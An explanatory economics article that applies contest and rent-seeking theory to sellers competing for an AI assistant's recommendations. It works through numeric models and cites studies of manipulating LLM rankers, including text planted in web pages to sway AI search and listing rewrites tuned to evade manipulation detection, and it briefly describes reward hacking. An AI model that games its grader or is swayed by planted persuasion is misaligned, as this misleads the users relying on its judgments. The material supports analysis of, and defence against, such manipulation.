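# Wasteful competition when many agents optimize against a common AI evaluator

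## What competition before a common AI evaluator is

Competition before a common AI evaluator occurs when several parties spend money or effort to influence the scores or choices of one AI system, and that system's output determines which of them gets something valuable. Web publishers compete for citations in AI-written answers, online sellers for a shopping assistant's recommendation, and developers for a high rank on AI-judged leaderboards. Much of this spending cancels out. If every seller pays to look better to the same assistant, it still recommends only one of them, and the sellers as a group are poorer by the amount they spent. Economists developed a theory of such contests decades ago to study lobbying, monopoly and theft, and much of it applies here.

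### Ten headphone sellers

Ten companies sell headphones at similar prices. Shoppers ask the same AI assistant which pair to buy, and it recommends only one. The recommendation is worth $1 million in profit to that pair's maker. The assistant is the *evaluator*, the AI system whose scores or choices decide who gets a prize. The companies are *contestants*, meaning anyone who spends resources to be chosen by the evaluator. The *prize*, written V, is what being chosen is worth to a contestant, here $1 million.

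That figure is invented, and real ones are scarce. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) cites the software company Airbyte, which credited optimization for AI search with nearly tripling its visibility in ChatGPT and bringing in a $100,000 deal. These figures come from a vendor's account, so they are better evidence of what companies hope to gain than of typical results.

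A contestant can spend on improvement or manipulation. *Improvement* is effort that raises the product's value to users, such as fitting a sturdier hinge, even if it doesn't raise the score. *Manipulation* is effort that raises the score without raising the value to users, such as filling the listing with phrases that move the assistant's ranking. The *dissipation rate* is the contestants' total spending divided by V. If each of the ten spends $30,000, the total is $300,000 and the rate is 30%. The rate doesn't measure waste, because it includes spending on improvement as well as manipulation.

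Real spending is hard to sort into improvement and manipulation, even with clear definitions. Much of it goes into generative engine optimization (GEO), which means rewriting content so that AI answer systems cite or recommend it. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) rewrote product listings and measured how far each moved when a language model ranked it against nine competitors. They also told the ranking models to demote listings that looked manipulative. Under this defense, an instruction to pile on superlatives lowered a listing by more than four places with GPT-5. When the researchers used an algorithm to refine that instruction to raise rank and avoid detection, the rewrites became more sober and factual, and listings gained half a place. They conclude that gains under this defense come from better content. That may be right, but the same models did both the flagging and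 the ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher rank does not show that shoppers are happier. Whether a rewrite is an improvement depends on what it does for users, which cannot be determined from the evaluator's output alone.

### Why the sellers overspend

Suppose the ten pairs of headphones are equally good and the assistant picks one as if by lottery, with one ticket per listing. A rewrite costs $30,000, gives shoppers no useful information, and earns the listing a second ticket. If nobody rewrites, each seller has a one-in-ten chance of being picked, worth $100,000 on average.

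Now one seller rewrites. It holds two of the eleven tickets, so its average winnings rise to about $182,000, or $152,000 after the $30,000 cost of rewriting. The extra $82,000 in winnings comes from the nine rivals, who lose about $9,000 each. Together, the ten sellers are worse off by the $30,000 spent on rewriting.

The rivals gain by rewriting too. A seller that holds out while the other nine rewrite has one ticket in nineteen, worth about $53,000. If it also rewrites, its chance returns to one in ten, and it keeps $70,000 on average after paying for the rewrite. However many others have already rewritten, a rewrite adds at least $47,000 to a seller's average winnings, which is more than the $30,000 it costs. So all ten rewrite, each has a 10% chance again, and each keeps an average of $70,000 instead of the $100,000 it would have had if none had rewritten. Economists call the harm to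 the rivals an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Because each seller ignores its rivals' losses, it spends more than all ten would choose if they could make a binding agreement.

The lottery is only an illustration. Under any rule that always awards the prize, the contestants' chances of winning sum to one, so their joint payoff is V minus everything they spend. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an equation. In its model, a publisher's payoff is its share of the attribution in an AI answer, minus a cost for moving its text away from what it originally wrote. The shares sum to one, so the publishers' joint welfare is one minus their total costs.

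This calculation assumes that the prize stays the same size, and it counts only sellers. If better listings drew in people who would otherwise have bought no headphones, V would grow and sellers would recover some of their spending. Shoppers may also benefit from improvements that lose sellers money. Dekel and colleagues score users' welfare separately, by how relevant the answer and its citations are. How much sellers spend depends on the rule for picking winners. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a dissipation rate of (N − 1)/N for N equal contestants, or 90% for ten, under the simplest version of the formula named after the economist Gordon Tullock.

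There is some direct evidence that AI search creates this kind of trap. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments that asked the search engines Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products, while varying how many of the four web pages contained text designed to sway the choice. An honest seller could raise its recommendation rate by adding such text, however many pages already had it. But when many sellers did so, they lowered one another's rates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by joining in, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had.

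Looking at a single round makes the outlook too bleak, because sellers compete repeatedly. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the same conflict as a game with no last round, in which manipulation also degrades the market over time. In this model, content providers are more likely to hold back if manipulation is expensive or if they care a lot about future income. The result is theoretical and depends on sellers being patient. A headphone brand with a twenty-year reputation might be patient enough, but a seller who opened an account last week probably isn't.

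### What a common evaluator adds

Companies competed for attention long before AI, but with a common AI evaluator, one model influences a great many decisions. A sales pitch that works on one shop assistant may fail with the next, whereas wording that raises a product in an AI assistant's ranking can work on query after query, so the seller only has to find it once. Because the listing is public, rivals can also read the wording and copy it.

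Bagga and colleagues found signs of such reuse. They started from fifteen very different instructions for rewriting a listing and had a language model refine each one against four ranking models. Although the rewriter never saw the shoppers' queries, the refined instructions converged on much the same recipe (keywords, a match with what buyers probably want, and a layout that is easy to scan). Most of them also beat their starting versions on two models not used in the refinement. But on those two models, no refined instruction raised a listing by more than 0.4 of a place on average, and many still lowered it. The experiment also changed only one listing at a time, so it does not show what happens when all ten sellers use the recipe.

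The closest evidence comes from *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which built a market out of real software tools. Ten tools that fetch data from Amazon competed for questions from AI buying agents, which saw only a short description of each tool. Each tool had an AI seller that wrote its description. The seller saw every rival's description and how often buyers had picked each tool, and was told only to get its own tool selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which picks were good. With four of the five models used as sellers, descriptions grew more boastful but buyers still found tools that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list, and the share of questions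 they got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random picking.

Rewriting a 300-character description takes an AI agent very little compute, so this market can hardly have wasted much on the rewriting itself. The damage came from bad choices. Easy copying seems to have two opposing effects. It shortens the time in which a trick benefits only its finder, which should discourage agents from putting resources into new tricks, but it also spreads each trick to everyone, which makes the evaluator's choices less informative.

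In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that using a single evaluator could either increase or reduce gaming. They examine the worry that one algorithm for all decisions gives everyone "one big target", starting from a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan. In that model, gaming raises a candidate's score on one measure by a lot, while real improvement raises the score on every measure by a little, so one evaluator favors gaming and many evaluators favor improvement. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a candidate who faces many evaluators can still pick one and game it, and that a single evaluator that averages many different scores can reward improvement as well as many evaluators can.

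If tricks that work on one AI assistant also work on others, ten assistants from ten companies may amount to one large target. The transfer that Bagga and colleagues observed could come from such tricks, but it could equally come from better content, because in the Kleinberg–Raghavan model a gain on every measure indicates real improvement.

### Gaming without rivals, pass marks and auctions

An AI system in training can learn to raise its reward without doing the task well, for instance by writing answers that look thorough to the model that grades them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Like manipulation, it involves a flawed score, but there are no rivals who lose when the system's reward goes up or who have to match it. A better score would in principle solve reward hacking, but it would not fully solve the problem with ten headphone sellers, because even under a perfect judge of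 quality they could spend more on outdoing one another than the better headphones are worth to shoppers.

Pass-or-fail classification has many participants but no scarce prize. Suppose the assistant gave a badge to every listing that scored above 80. A seller that gamed its way to 81 would take nothing from the other nine and would have no reason to go on to 95. Hedden and Raghavan draw a similar line in hiring. If firms take everyone above a fixed threshold, the number of people hired depends on the scoring. They think a fixed number of jobs is more realistic, and in that case the same number of candidates go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. The distinction can blur in practice, because an operator may raise the pass mark whenever scores drift upward, and then one seller's gaming makes it harder for the others to pass.

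In an ordinary auction, the winner's payment is transferred to someone else, not used up. If the assistant's operator sold the recommendation to the highest bidder for $900,000, the operator would have the $900,000 and the losing bidders would keep their money. If the ten sellers instead spend $90,000 each on rewriting, the same total is used up on labor and computing. *The social cost of contestable benefits* (Hillman and Long, 2017) gives the example of theft, which only moves money from one person to another, but would-be thieves use up time and resources in planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The paper adds that such contests are endemic where people cannot pay with money and must please a decision-maker to get a benefit, as in academic publishing, where authors revise repeatedly to satisfy reviewers. An assistant that takes no money for its recommendations puts sellers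 in a similar position. That policy may be well justified, since a paid recommendation is hard to trust, but it moves the competition from bids to effort.

### The origin of rent-seeking theory

The idea that competition for a prize can use up the prize goes back to Tullock's 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Economists had recently begun to measure the harm from monopoly and had found it small; Arnold Harberger's estimate for the United States was 0.07% of national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls his explanation, which was that firms pay to become monopolists. A firm that spends $99 to drive out its competitors and then earns $100 shows a profit of $1, so a statistician who looks at profits would find almost no harm. Two journals rejected the paper as wrong and a third because its ideas were already well known, before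 a new and obscure journal published it to little response. Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, independently reached essentially the same theory and named it rent-seeking, a rent being, roughly, income from a privileged position that open competition would remove. She observed that where governments gave out import licenses in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could profit from building more plant even while its existing plant was partly idle. She put rents at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and those from Turkish import licenses at about 15% of national product in 1968. Her work on Turkey also found a clear case of manipulation, in which exporters shipped stones, dumped them overboard and collected the export subsidy, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*.

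Krueger's percentages measure the size of the prizes, not the spending to win them. Estimating the spending from the prizes requires an assumption, which Posner spelled out in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), a draft of an article published in 1975. If anyone may compete to become a monopolist, firms keep spending until the last dollar buys just one dollar of expected profit, and with constant costs the whole expected profit turns into cost. Applied to Harberger's data, this raised the estimated loss from monopoly from about 0.1% of national product to about 3.4%. Posner did not trust the number, because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from unusually high profits, and on this theory a monopolist's profits should look normal. Posner had assumed full dissipation, which no one had measured. Hillman and Long report that direct measurement remains difficult because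 data are lacking and people deny that they were competing for privileges. Krueger also saw that a transfer can start a contest of its own. A bribe merely moves money to an official, but the prospect of bribes leads people to spend years on education and job-hunting to become officials.

### Where the losses fall

Contestants use up resources. The ten headphone sellers, for example, pay $300,000 for rewrites that don't change anyone's chance of winning. The evaluator may also pick the wrong winner, so that shoppers buy the best-optimized headphones while a better pair goes unsold. Work on quality also goes undone, because sellers put money and skill into their listings that could have gone into a better hinge.

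## Noisy evaluators and the Tullock contest

In the headphone lottery, a seller could buy one rewrite at a fixed price or none. Real sellers choose how much to spend, and predicting that choice requires a contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. The standard one comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 article *Efficient Rent Seeking*. If n contestants exert efforts x₁ to xₙ, contestant i wins with probability

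pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r, the evaluator's decisiveness, measures how strongly it reacts to differences in effort. Suppose one of two headphone sellers makes twice the effort of the other. That seller is twice as likely to win as its rival if r = 1, four times as likely if r = 2, and about 1.4 times as likely if r = 0.5. If r = 0, effort makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches one in which the greatest effort always wins.

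Even if the assistant itself is not random, the outcome is uncertain for a seller whenever the assistant's choice depends on things the seller cannot foresee, such as how the shopper words the question or which listing comes first. *Contest Functions*, a 2012 survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, accordingly treats a low r as a sign of a noisy contest.

### What ten equal sellers spend

Let a unit of effort cost c dollars, so that a seller expects a profit of pᵢV − cxᵢ. It adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly c. Under Tullock's rule, an extra unit raises the chance of winning by r·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ. If the sellers are identical, each wins with probability 1/n, and the condition becomes

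r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = c

Each seller therefore spends cx = r(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend r(n − 1)V/n. Dividing by V gives the dissipation rate, r(n − 1)/n. Corchón derives the same results in the 2007 survey *The theory of contests*.

With ten sellers, a $1 million prize and r = 1, each seller spends $90,000, for a total of $900,000, and makes an average profit of $10,000. With r = 0.5, each spends $45,000, for a total of $450,000, and the average profit is $55,000.

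These totals are well above the $300,000 that the sellers spent when they could buy only one rewrite each. The lottery gave every listing a free ticket, whereas under Tullock's rule a seller that spends nothing has no chance if any rival spends something. If each seller keeps its free ticket and can buy any number of extra tickets at $30,000 each, it buys two and spends $60,000, because the free ticket replaces the first $30,000 it would otherwise have spent. A real assistant probably resembles this version, since it may recommend a product whose maker has done nothing to influence it.

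The formula holds only when r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two sellers and about 1.11 for ten. Up to that threshold, it describes a pure equilibrium, a set of fixed spending levels at which no seller gains by changing its own. Each seller's expected profit is V(n − r(n − 1))/n², which falls to zero at the threshold, where the sellers together spend the whole prize. Above the threshold, the formula gives a negative profit. With two sellers and r = 3, for example, they would together spend 150% of the prize, and either would do better by spending nothing. No pure equilibrium above the threshold has all the sellers spending the same amount.

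### Unequal costs

Some sellers can influence an assistant more cheaply than others, perhaps because they employ specialists. With two contestants and r = 1, the conditions for each to stop adding effort are

Vx₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and Vx₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing one by the other gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so both contestants spend the same amount of money, but the one with lower costs gets more effort for it. Their total spending is 2Vc₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². Hausken (2016) obtains the same total in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests* for contestants with a single way to exert effort. With equal costs they spend 0.50V in total, and if one pays four times as much per unit of effort, they spend 0.32V. For a $1 million prize, each seller then spends $160,000 instead of $250,000, and the low-cost seller wins 80% of the time. The high-cost seller cuts back because its money buys so little effort, and its rival can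 then win without spending as much.

A preference built into the evaluator has the same effect. In Corchón's version of the contest, the evaluator can give one contestant's effort more weight. If it gives a famous brand's effort four times the weight of an equally efficient rival's, the brand again wins 80% of the time and the two again spend a combined 0.32V.

When there are more sellers, a small disadvantage can drive one out. Corchón gives a general condition for which contestants stay active when r = 1. Suppose nine of the ten headphone sellers have the same unit cost. If the tenth pays 10% more, it wins only about 2% of the time. If it pays 12.5% more, it does best to spend nothing, because competition among the others leaves too little profit for a slightly less efficient seller.

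### Free entry

Sellers also choose whether to enter. Suppose entry costs F, which might be the cost of launching a product or the income a seller gives up by not doing something else. With r = 1, each of n sellers earns V/n² before paying F, so sellers keep entering until V/n² falls to F, which happens when n is about the square root of V/F. Their effort then costs V − V/n in total, and their entry costs nF, which equals V/n. The sum is V, so the sellers use up the whole prize.

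If the entry cost were $10,000, exactly ten sellers would enter, as in the running example. They would spend a total of $900,000 on effort and $100,000 on entry, and none would make a profit on average. If the entry cost were $100, a hundred sellers would enter, spending a total of $990,000 on effort and $10,000 on entry.

A less decisive evaluator would not help these sellers in the long run. With r = 0.5 and the $10,000 entry cost, the profit left to each seller attracts newcomers until there are fifty, who together spend $490,000 on effort and $500,000 on entry. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* confirms that total spending in the long run does not depend on r. If noise is added to reduce waste, the saving at ten sellers may therefore disappear as others join.

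An operator could cap the number of sellers, but sellers would then have a reason to compete for the places. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* raises this objection to the assumption that whoever awards a monopoly also fixes the number of bidders. Some entry spending, such as the cost of designing good headphones, improves the product and is not waste.

### Whether cheaper AI tools increase waste

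In the basic contest, AI tools that make manipulation cheaper do not increase total spending, because c does not appear in the formula for the total. If a writing tool halves the cost of manipulation for all ten sellers, each produces twice as much manipulation, still spends $90,000, and still has a 10% chance of winning. Cheaper tools also leave total spending unchanged if each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. With r = 1 and costs that rise with the square of effort, the ten sellers spend $450,000 in total, however cheap the tool is.

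*How Wasteful is Signaling?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its contestants spend money to prove how good they are. The share of the benefit they waste depends partly on how much cheaper the proof is for a good contestant than for a bad one, but not on how costly the proof is overall. In the textbook case, they waste half the benefit. If the good contestants' cost advantage grew only half as steeply with quality, they would waste two-thirds. The model assumes that a change in difficulty multiplies everyone's costs by the same factor, which may not be true of a real tool.

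So a tool's effect on total spending depends on whom it helps. When two sellers have a fourfold cost gap, a tool that helps the weaker one catch up raises total spending from 0.32V to 0.50V. A tool available only to the stronger one widens the gap to ninefold and reduces total spending to 0.18V. General-purpose AI models are cheap and widely available, which is a reason to expect narrower gaps and therefore more spending. They could also bring back sellers whom slightly higher costs had kept out.

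Easier entry has a smaller effect. When the entry cost fell from $10,000 to $100, spending on effort rose by 10% and total spending stayed at $1 million. Spending on effort rises much more if something other than cost had kept the number of sellers small. With r = 1, going from two sellers to ten raises it from 0.50V to 0.90V.

AI may also add new methods of influence. Hausken studies two contestants who can each add several kinds of effort together, one with r = 1 and the others with diminishing returns. Extra methods lower total spending as long as both contestants still use the original one, because they reach the same total influence with less spending. Hausken contrasts this with earlier work in which the kinds of effort multiply one another. A contestant then needs all of them, and extra methods raise spending. The additive model fits better if good reviews and a rewritten listing can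 substitute for each other, while the multiplicative model fits better if the assistant ignores any product that lacks one of them.

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends Tullock's contest to human creators who compete for attention with an AI trained on their work. The AI's output grows with theirs rather than being chosen strategically. The model has one pure-strategy equilibrium if the AI's output responds at least as strongly to human output as the audience does. In a simple case with a fixed audience and AI output equal to the human total, the AI takes half the attention, so the humans compete for the other half and put in half as much effort as they would without the AI.

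Harm can grow even when spending stays the same. If every seller doubles its manipulation, the same seller may win, but shoppers have to read worse listings. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) ran repeated simulations of competition for citations in AI answers. The most advanced GEO methods adapted to the platform's usual defenses, and the resulting rewrites made the documents worse and added unsupported claims.

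### Softmax evaluators

The finding that cheaper effort leaves spending unchanged depends on the shape of the evaluator's rule. Under Tullock's rule, only the ratio of efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference matters:

pᵢ = exp(kxᵢ) / (exp(kx₁) + exp(kx₂) + … + exp(kxₙ))

Machine-learning researchers call this formula a softmax. The variable x is the number of points a seller's effort adds to its score, and k measures how strongly the evaluator reacts to a point. With k = 1, each extra point multiplies a listing's odds against any rival by about 2.7, whether the scores are low or high.

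A seller that spends nothing still has a chance under this rule, so a contest may never start. With two sellers and a constant cost per point, neither spends anything if a point costs at least kV/4. For a $1 million prize and k = 1, the threshold is $250,000 per point. Cheaper tools could therefore start a contest that high costs had prevented. Hirshleifer points out that two sellers would never both spend nothing under the ratio rule, because the smallest outlay would then raise a seller's chance from 50% to 100%. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun find that with a constant cost per point and high or intermediate noise, at most one contestant spends anything. When noise is low, some contestants choose their effort at random.

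Constant costs are a poor description of rewriting, though, since the easy changes come first. Let x points cost cx²/2, so that each further point costs more than the last. Under the softmax rule, an extra point raises the chance of winning by k·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If all n sellers have the same score, a seller stops when

kV(n − 1)/n² = cx

Putting this value of x into the cost and adding up over all n sellers gives total spending of

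k²V²(n − 1)² / (2cn³)

Now c remains in the formula, and halving c doubles total spending. With ten sellers, a $1 million prize, k = 1 and c = $200,000, each seller buys 0.45 points for $20,250, for a total of $202,500. If a new tool halves c, each buys 0.9 points for $40,500, and the total rises to $405,000.

When everyone doubles their effort, the value of an extra unit halves under the ratio rule, which exactly offsets the unit's lower price. The value doesn't change under the softmax rule, so sellers keep buying until rising costs make it unprofitable to buy more.

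The formula can also fail if c is too small. A seller with a small chance of winning gets increasing returns from extra points, and might do better with one big push than with the same effort as everyone else. Rising costs rule that out if c is at least k²V/(6√3), or about 0.096k²V, because a seller's profit curve then bends downward everywhere. This condition is sufficient for a pure equilibrium with equal efforts, whatever the number of sellers. In the example it requires c to be at least about $96,000, which both cases satisfy. At c = $50,000, the formula gives $810,000, but that figure is not a prediction because a seller could profit by departing from the common effort level.

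### Which rule a language model follows

The way a language model generates text is a reason to expect softmax behavior from it. The model scores every candidate for the next word or part of a word, then usually draws one at random with softmax probabilities. If the assistant answers with a single letter from A to J, one per listing, its choice among the ten letters follows a softmax of their scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model picks the candidate with the highest score.

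But sellers pay for rewrites, so the rule they face also depends on how many points in the model's internal scores their spending buys. If every doubling of spending adds the same number of points, a softmax over points is exactly Tullock's rule over dollars, because exp(k·a·ln x) equals x raised to the power ka, where a is the number of points gained when spending grows about 2.7-fold. Cheaper tools then give every seller the same number of extra points and change nothing else. If points grow with the square root of spending, as in the quadratic example, cheaper tools raise total spending. Jia and colleagues likewise note that the two rules are the same up to a logarithm. Giebe and Gürtler (2026) prove a related result, that for a large class of contests, a model in which skill and effort multiply is strategically equivalent to one in which they add.

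Noise can produce either rule even if the assistant always picks the listing it rates highest. Jia and colleagues describe contests in which each contestant's performance combines effort with luck, and the best performance wins. If luck adds to effort and follows the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the chances of winning follow the softmax rule. If luck multiplies effort and has a matching distribution, they follow the ratio rule. Softmax would therefore fit better if luck typically shifts high and low scores by a similar number of points.

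The economist Stergios Skaperdas identified the assumptions behind both rules in 1996. As Corchón presents them, any effort gives some chance of winning, more effort helps a contestant and hurts its rivals, and chances depend on effort, not on who the contestants are. Contestants who stay out have no influence, and removing one contestant leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. These conditions imply that each contestant's chance is some increasing function of its effort, divided by the sum of that function across all contestants. The rule must be Tullock's if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number never changes the chances, and the softmax if adding the same amount to everyone's effort never does.

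Those last two conditions suggest an experiment. Suppose two sellers spend $20,000 and $40,000, and the assistant picks the bigger spender two-thirds of the time. The table shows each rule's predictions if the sellers change their spending, assuming r = 1 for the ratio rule and a constant number of points per dollar for the softmax.

| Spending by the two sellers | Chances under the ratio rule | Chances under the softmax rule |
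|---|---|---|
| $20,000 and $40,000 | 33% and 67% | 33% and 67% |
| Both double, to $40,000 and $80,000 | 33% and 67% | 20% and 80% |
| Both add $20,000, to $40,000 and $60,000 | 40% and 60% | 33% and 67% |
| $0 and $40,000 | 0% and 100% | 20% and 80% |

Passing the doubling test would not prove that the ratio rule is right. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of rules that depend on differences in effort and can also pass the test.

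A language model might also follow neither rule. Both imply that a new listing takes customers from the others in proportion to their existing chances, but a near copy of an existing listing would more plausibly take customers mainly from the one it copies. An experimenter can check this by removing one listing and seeing whether the odds among the rest change. Both rules also assume that only effort counts, but position in the list can matter too, as it did in Tang and colleagues' software-tool market. Shuffling the order for each query would average out that effect in an experiment, but sellers in a real market would still face it.

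Researchers have had trouble separating the rules in other settings. Hwang noted that there was no consensus on which rule was more plausible, built a formula that includes both as limiting cases, and fitted it to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Jia and colleagues explain that efforts are usually hidden and that results also affect effort. In a study of professional basketball, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided.

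AI evaluators are easier to study in this respect. A researcher can commission listings at several budgets, assign them at random, and put the same choice to the assistant thousands of times. The most useful measurement for predicting the effect of cheaper tools would be how many points each doubling of the budget adds. A constant gain would suggest that the ratio rule holds and that cheaper tools would leave total spending unchanged. If each doubling added more than the last, cheaper tools would probably raise total spending.

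## Evaluators that always pick the highest score and the all-pay auction

An assistant running at temperature zero picks whichever listing has the highest score. If sellers can also predict their scores, perhaps by testing drafts on the same model, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, the limiting case of Tullock's contest. In an all-pay auction, the highest score always wins and losers do not get their spending back.

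### Why no fixed budget is stable

Suppose two sellers with equally good headphones compete for a $1 million prize, and a seller's score rises with its spending. If both spend $300,000, each wins half the time, and either could win every time by spending one dollar more. The same is true if both spend $900,000. If both spend $1 million, each loses $500,000 on average and would do better to spend nothing. Unequal budgets are also unstable. If one seller spends $300,000 and the other $200,000, the loser would do better to spend either nothing or just over $300,000, while the winner could spend almost $100,000 less and still win.

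The all-pay auction therefore has no pure equilibrium, only mixed ones in which sellers choose their budgets at random. Sellers don't need to randomize deliberately, as long as rivals cannot predict their budgets. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contestants who value the prize differently. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, then worked out the full set of equilibria.

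### Two sellers with different values

Suppose the recommendation is worth v₁ = $1 million to seller A but only v₂ = $600,000 to seller B, which earns less on each pair. B never spends more than $600,000, because it would lose money even if it won. A can therefore guarantee a win by spending just over $600,000, which leaves it a profit of just under $400,000.

In equilibrium, A earns exactly this $400,000 on average and B earns nothing. Each seller must also be indifferent among all the budgets it might choose, or it would stop choosing some of them. Let G₁(x) be the chance that A spends x or less, and G₂(x) the same for B. If B spends x, it wins with probability G₁(x), and if A spends x, it wins with probability G₂(x). The two conditions are

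v₂G₁(x) − x = 0 and v₁G₂(x) − x = v₁ − v₂

which give

G₁(x) = x/v₂ and G₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + x)/v₁

for budgets from zero to v₂. A's budget is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $600,000, so it averages $300,000. B spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise chooses from the same range as A, for an average of $180,000. Together they spend $480,000. B wins 30% of the time, because it competes 60% of the time and then wins half the contests.

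If A always won without spending anything, the sellers would gain $1 million. Instead, they keep $400,000. They spend $480,000 and lose the remaining $120,000 because the recommendation goes to B 30% of the time, although it is worth $400,000 less to B than to A.

Baye and colleagues point out that differences in value can also stand for differences in ability. Suppose the recommendation is worth $1 million to both sellers, but B pays two-thirds more than A for each point of score. Their scores follow the same pattern as before, so B again wins 30% of the time. But because B's points cost more, B's average spending rises to $300,000, the same as A's, for a total of $600,000.

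In general, if A's cost per point is a fraction k of B's, the two sellers spend kV in total in the all-pay auction. That is V when their costs are equal and 0.25V when B's cost per point is four times A's, compared with 0.50V and 0.32V in Tullock's contest with r = 1. A fully decisive evaluator therefore causes more spending than the Tullock lottery when the sellers' costs are similar, but less once one seller's cost per point is more than about 2.4 times the other's. It also makes total spending more sensitive to tools that help the weaker seller. Closing a fourfold cost gap raises the total by 56% in the lottery and by 300% in the all-pay auction.

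### More than two sellers

When two sellers have the same costs and values, each one's budget is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to V. On average, each spends V/2, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth and neither makes a profit.

Adding equal rivals does not change average total spending. If ten sellers all use the same strategy, a seller that spends x beats the other nine with probability G(x)⁹. It earns zero on average if V·G(x)⁹ = x, so G(x) = (x/V)^(1/9). With a $1 million prize, each seller spends $100,000 on average, but the amount varies widely. Half the time it spends less than about $2,000, and about 7% of the time it spends more than $500,000. On average, the winner spends about $526,000 and the nine losers together waste about $474,000.

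Ten equal sellers could also settle into other patterns. Two of them might compete as if they were alone while the other eight spend nothing, and Baye and colleagues find a continuum of equilibria between that pattern and the one in which all ten compete. The sellers' total spending averages $1 million in every equilibrium, so the number of active sellers is a poor measure of how much money is wasted under a decisive evaluator.

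In the all-pay auction, slight differences between sellers reduce the number who compete. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than everyone else, only A and B spend anything. A third seller with a 1% disadvantage relative to B drops out, whereas in the Tullock lottery with ten sellers, a seller with a 10% cost disadvantage stayed in and won about 2% of the time. Hillman and Riley use unequal values to explain why so few groups take part in contests for political favors, and why those groups spend so little compared with what they could win.

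If several sellers are exactly as strong as B, more than one of them may compete with A. A second active rival lowers total spending because A spends less on average. When both rivals value the recommendation at $600,000 and follow the same strategy, formulas from Baye and colleagues give a total of about $464,000, compared with $480,000 for A and B alone. A's profit stays at $400,000.

### Headstarts from known quality

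Now suppose the evaluator adds points for direct evidence of quality, such as repair records, to the points sellers get from spending. A's headphones are better, so A has a *headstart*, a lead in score before either seller spends anything. Let h be the amount B must spend to make up that lead. The prize and the cost per point are the same for both sellers.

B must spend more than h to have any chance. In equilibrium, it spends nothing with probability h/V and otherwise chooses a budget between h and V. A also spends nothing with probability h/V, relying on its lead, and otherwise spends between zero and V − h. The average amounts are

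(V − h)²/(2V) for A and (V² − h²)/(2V) for B

and they add up to V − h. Each dollar of headstart therefore saves a dollar of spending. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) gives the corresponding profits, which are h for the leader and zero for its rival. If h is at least V, catching up costs more than the prize is worth, so neither seller spends anything and A always wins.

The table compares a $400,000 headstart with the other advantages. The prize is worth $1 million to A in every case. A makes a profit of $400,000 and B makes none, except where the sellers are equal.

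| A's advantage | A's average spending | B's average spending | Total | How often B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| The prize is worth only $600,000 to B | $300,000 | $180,000 | $480,000 | 30% |
| B pays two-thirds more per point | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | 30% |
| A starts $400,000 ahead | $180,000 | $420,000 | $600,000 | 42% |

*Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) also finds that headstarts affect strategy very differently from differences in value. A headstart lets the stronger seller spend less, while a cost advantage discourages the weaker one from spending. Each reduces total spending to $600,000 in this example, but the better headphones win 58% of the time with the headstart and 70% with the cost advantage.

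An evaluator that measures quality accurately can therefore reduce waste, even if sellers can still manipulate it. But if the two best pairs of headphones are equally good, neither has a head start, and their makers together spend the full value of the prize trying to win it, however accurate the evaluator is. A head start that comes from fame rather than quality saves just as much money, but it favors the wrong product.

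The saving also depends on the cost of closing the gap. Suppose A's quality is worth 20 points and each point from a better listing costs $20,000, so h is $400,000. If an AI tool halves the cost of a point for both sellers, h falls to $200,000, total spending rises from $600,000 to $800,000, and A wins only 52% of the time. To preserve the saving, the operator would have to double the points it gives for quality.

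Without a headstart, a tool that is equally useful to everyone doesn't change how much contestants spend in equilibrium. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, explain why this holds when contestants are identical. Ranking them by effort gives the same order as ranking them by what they spend on it, so equilibrium spending doesn't depend on how costly effort is.

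### Nearly deterministic evaluators

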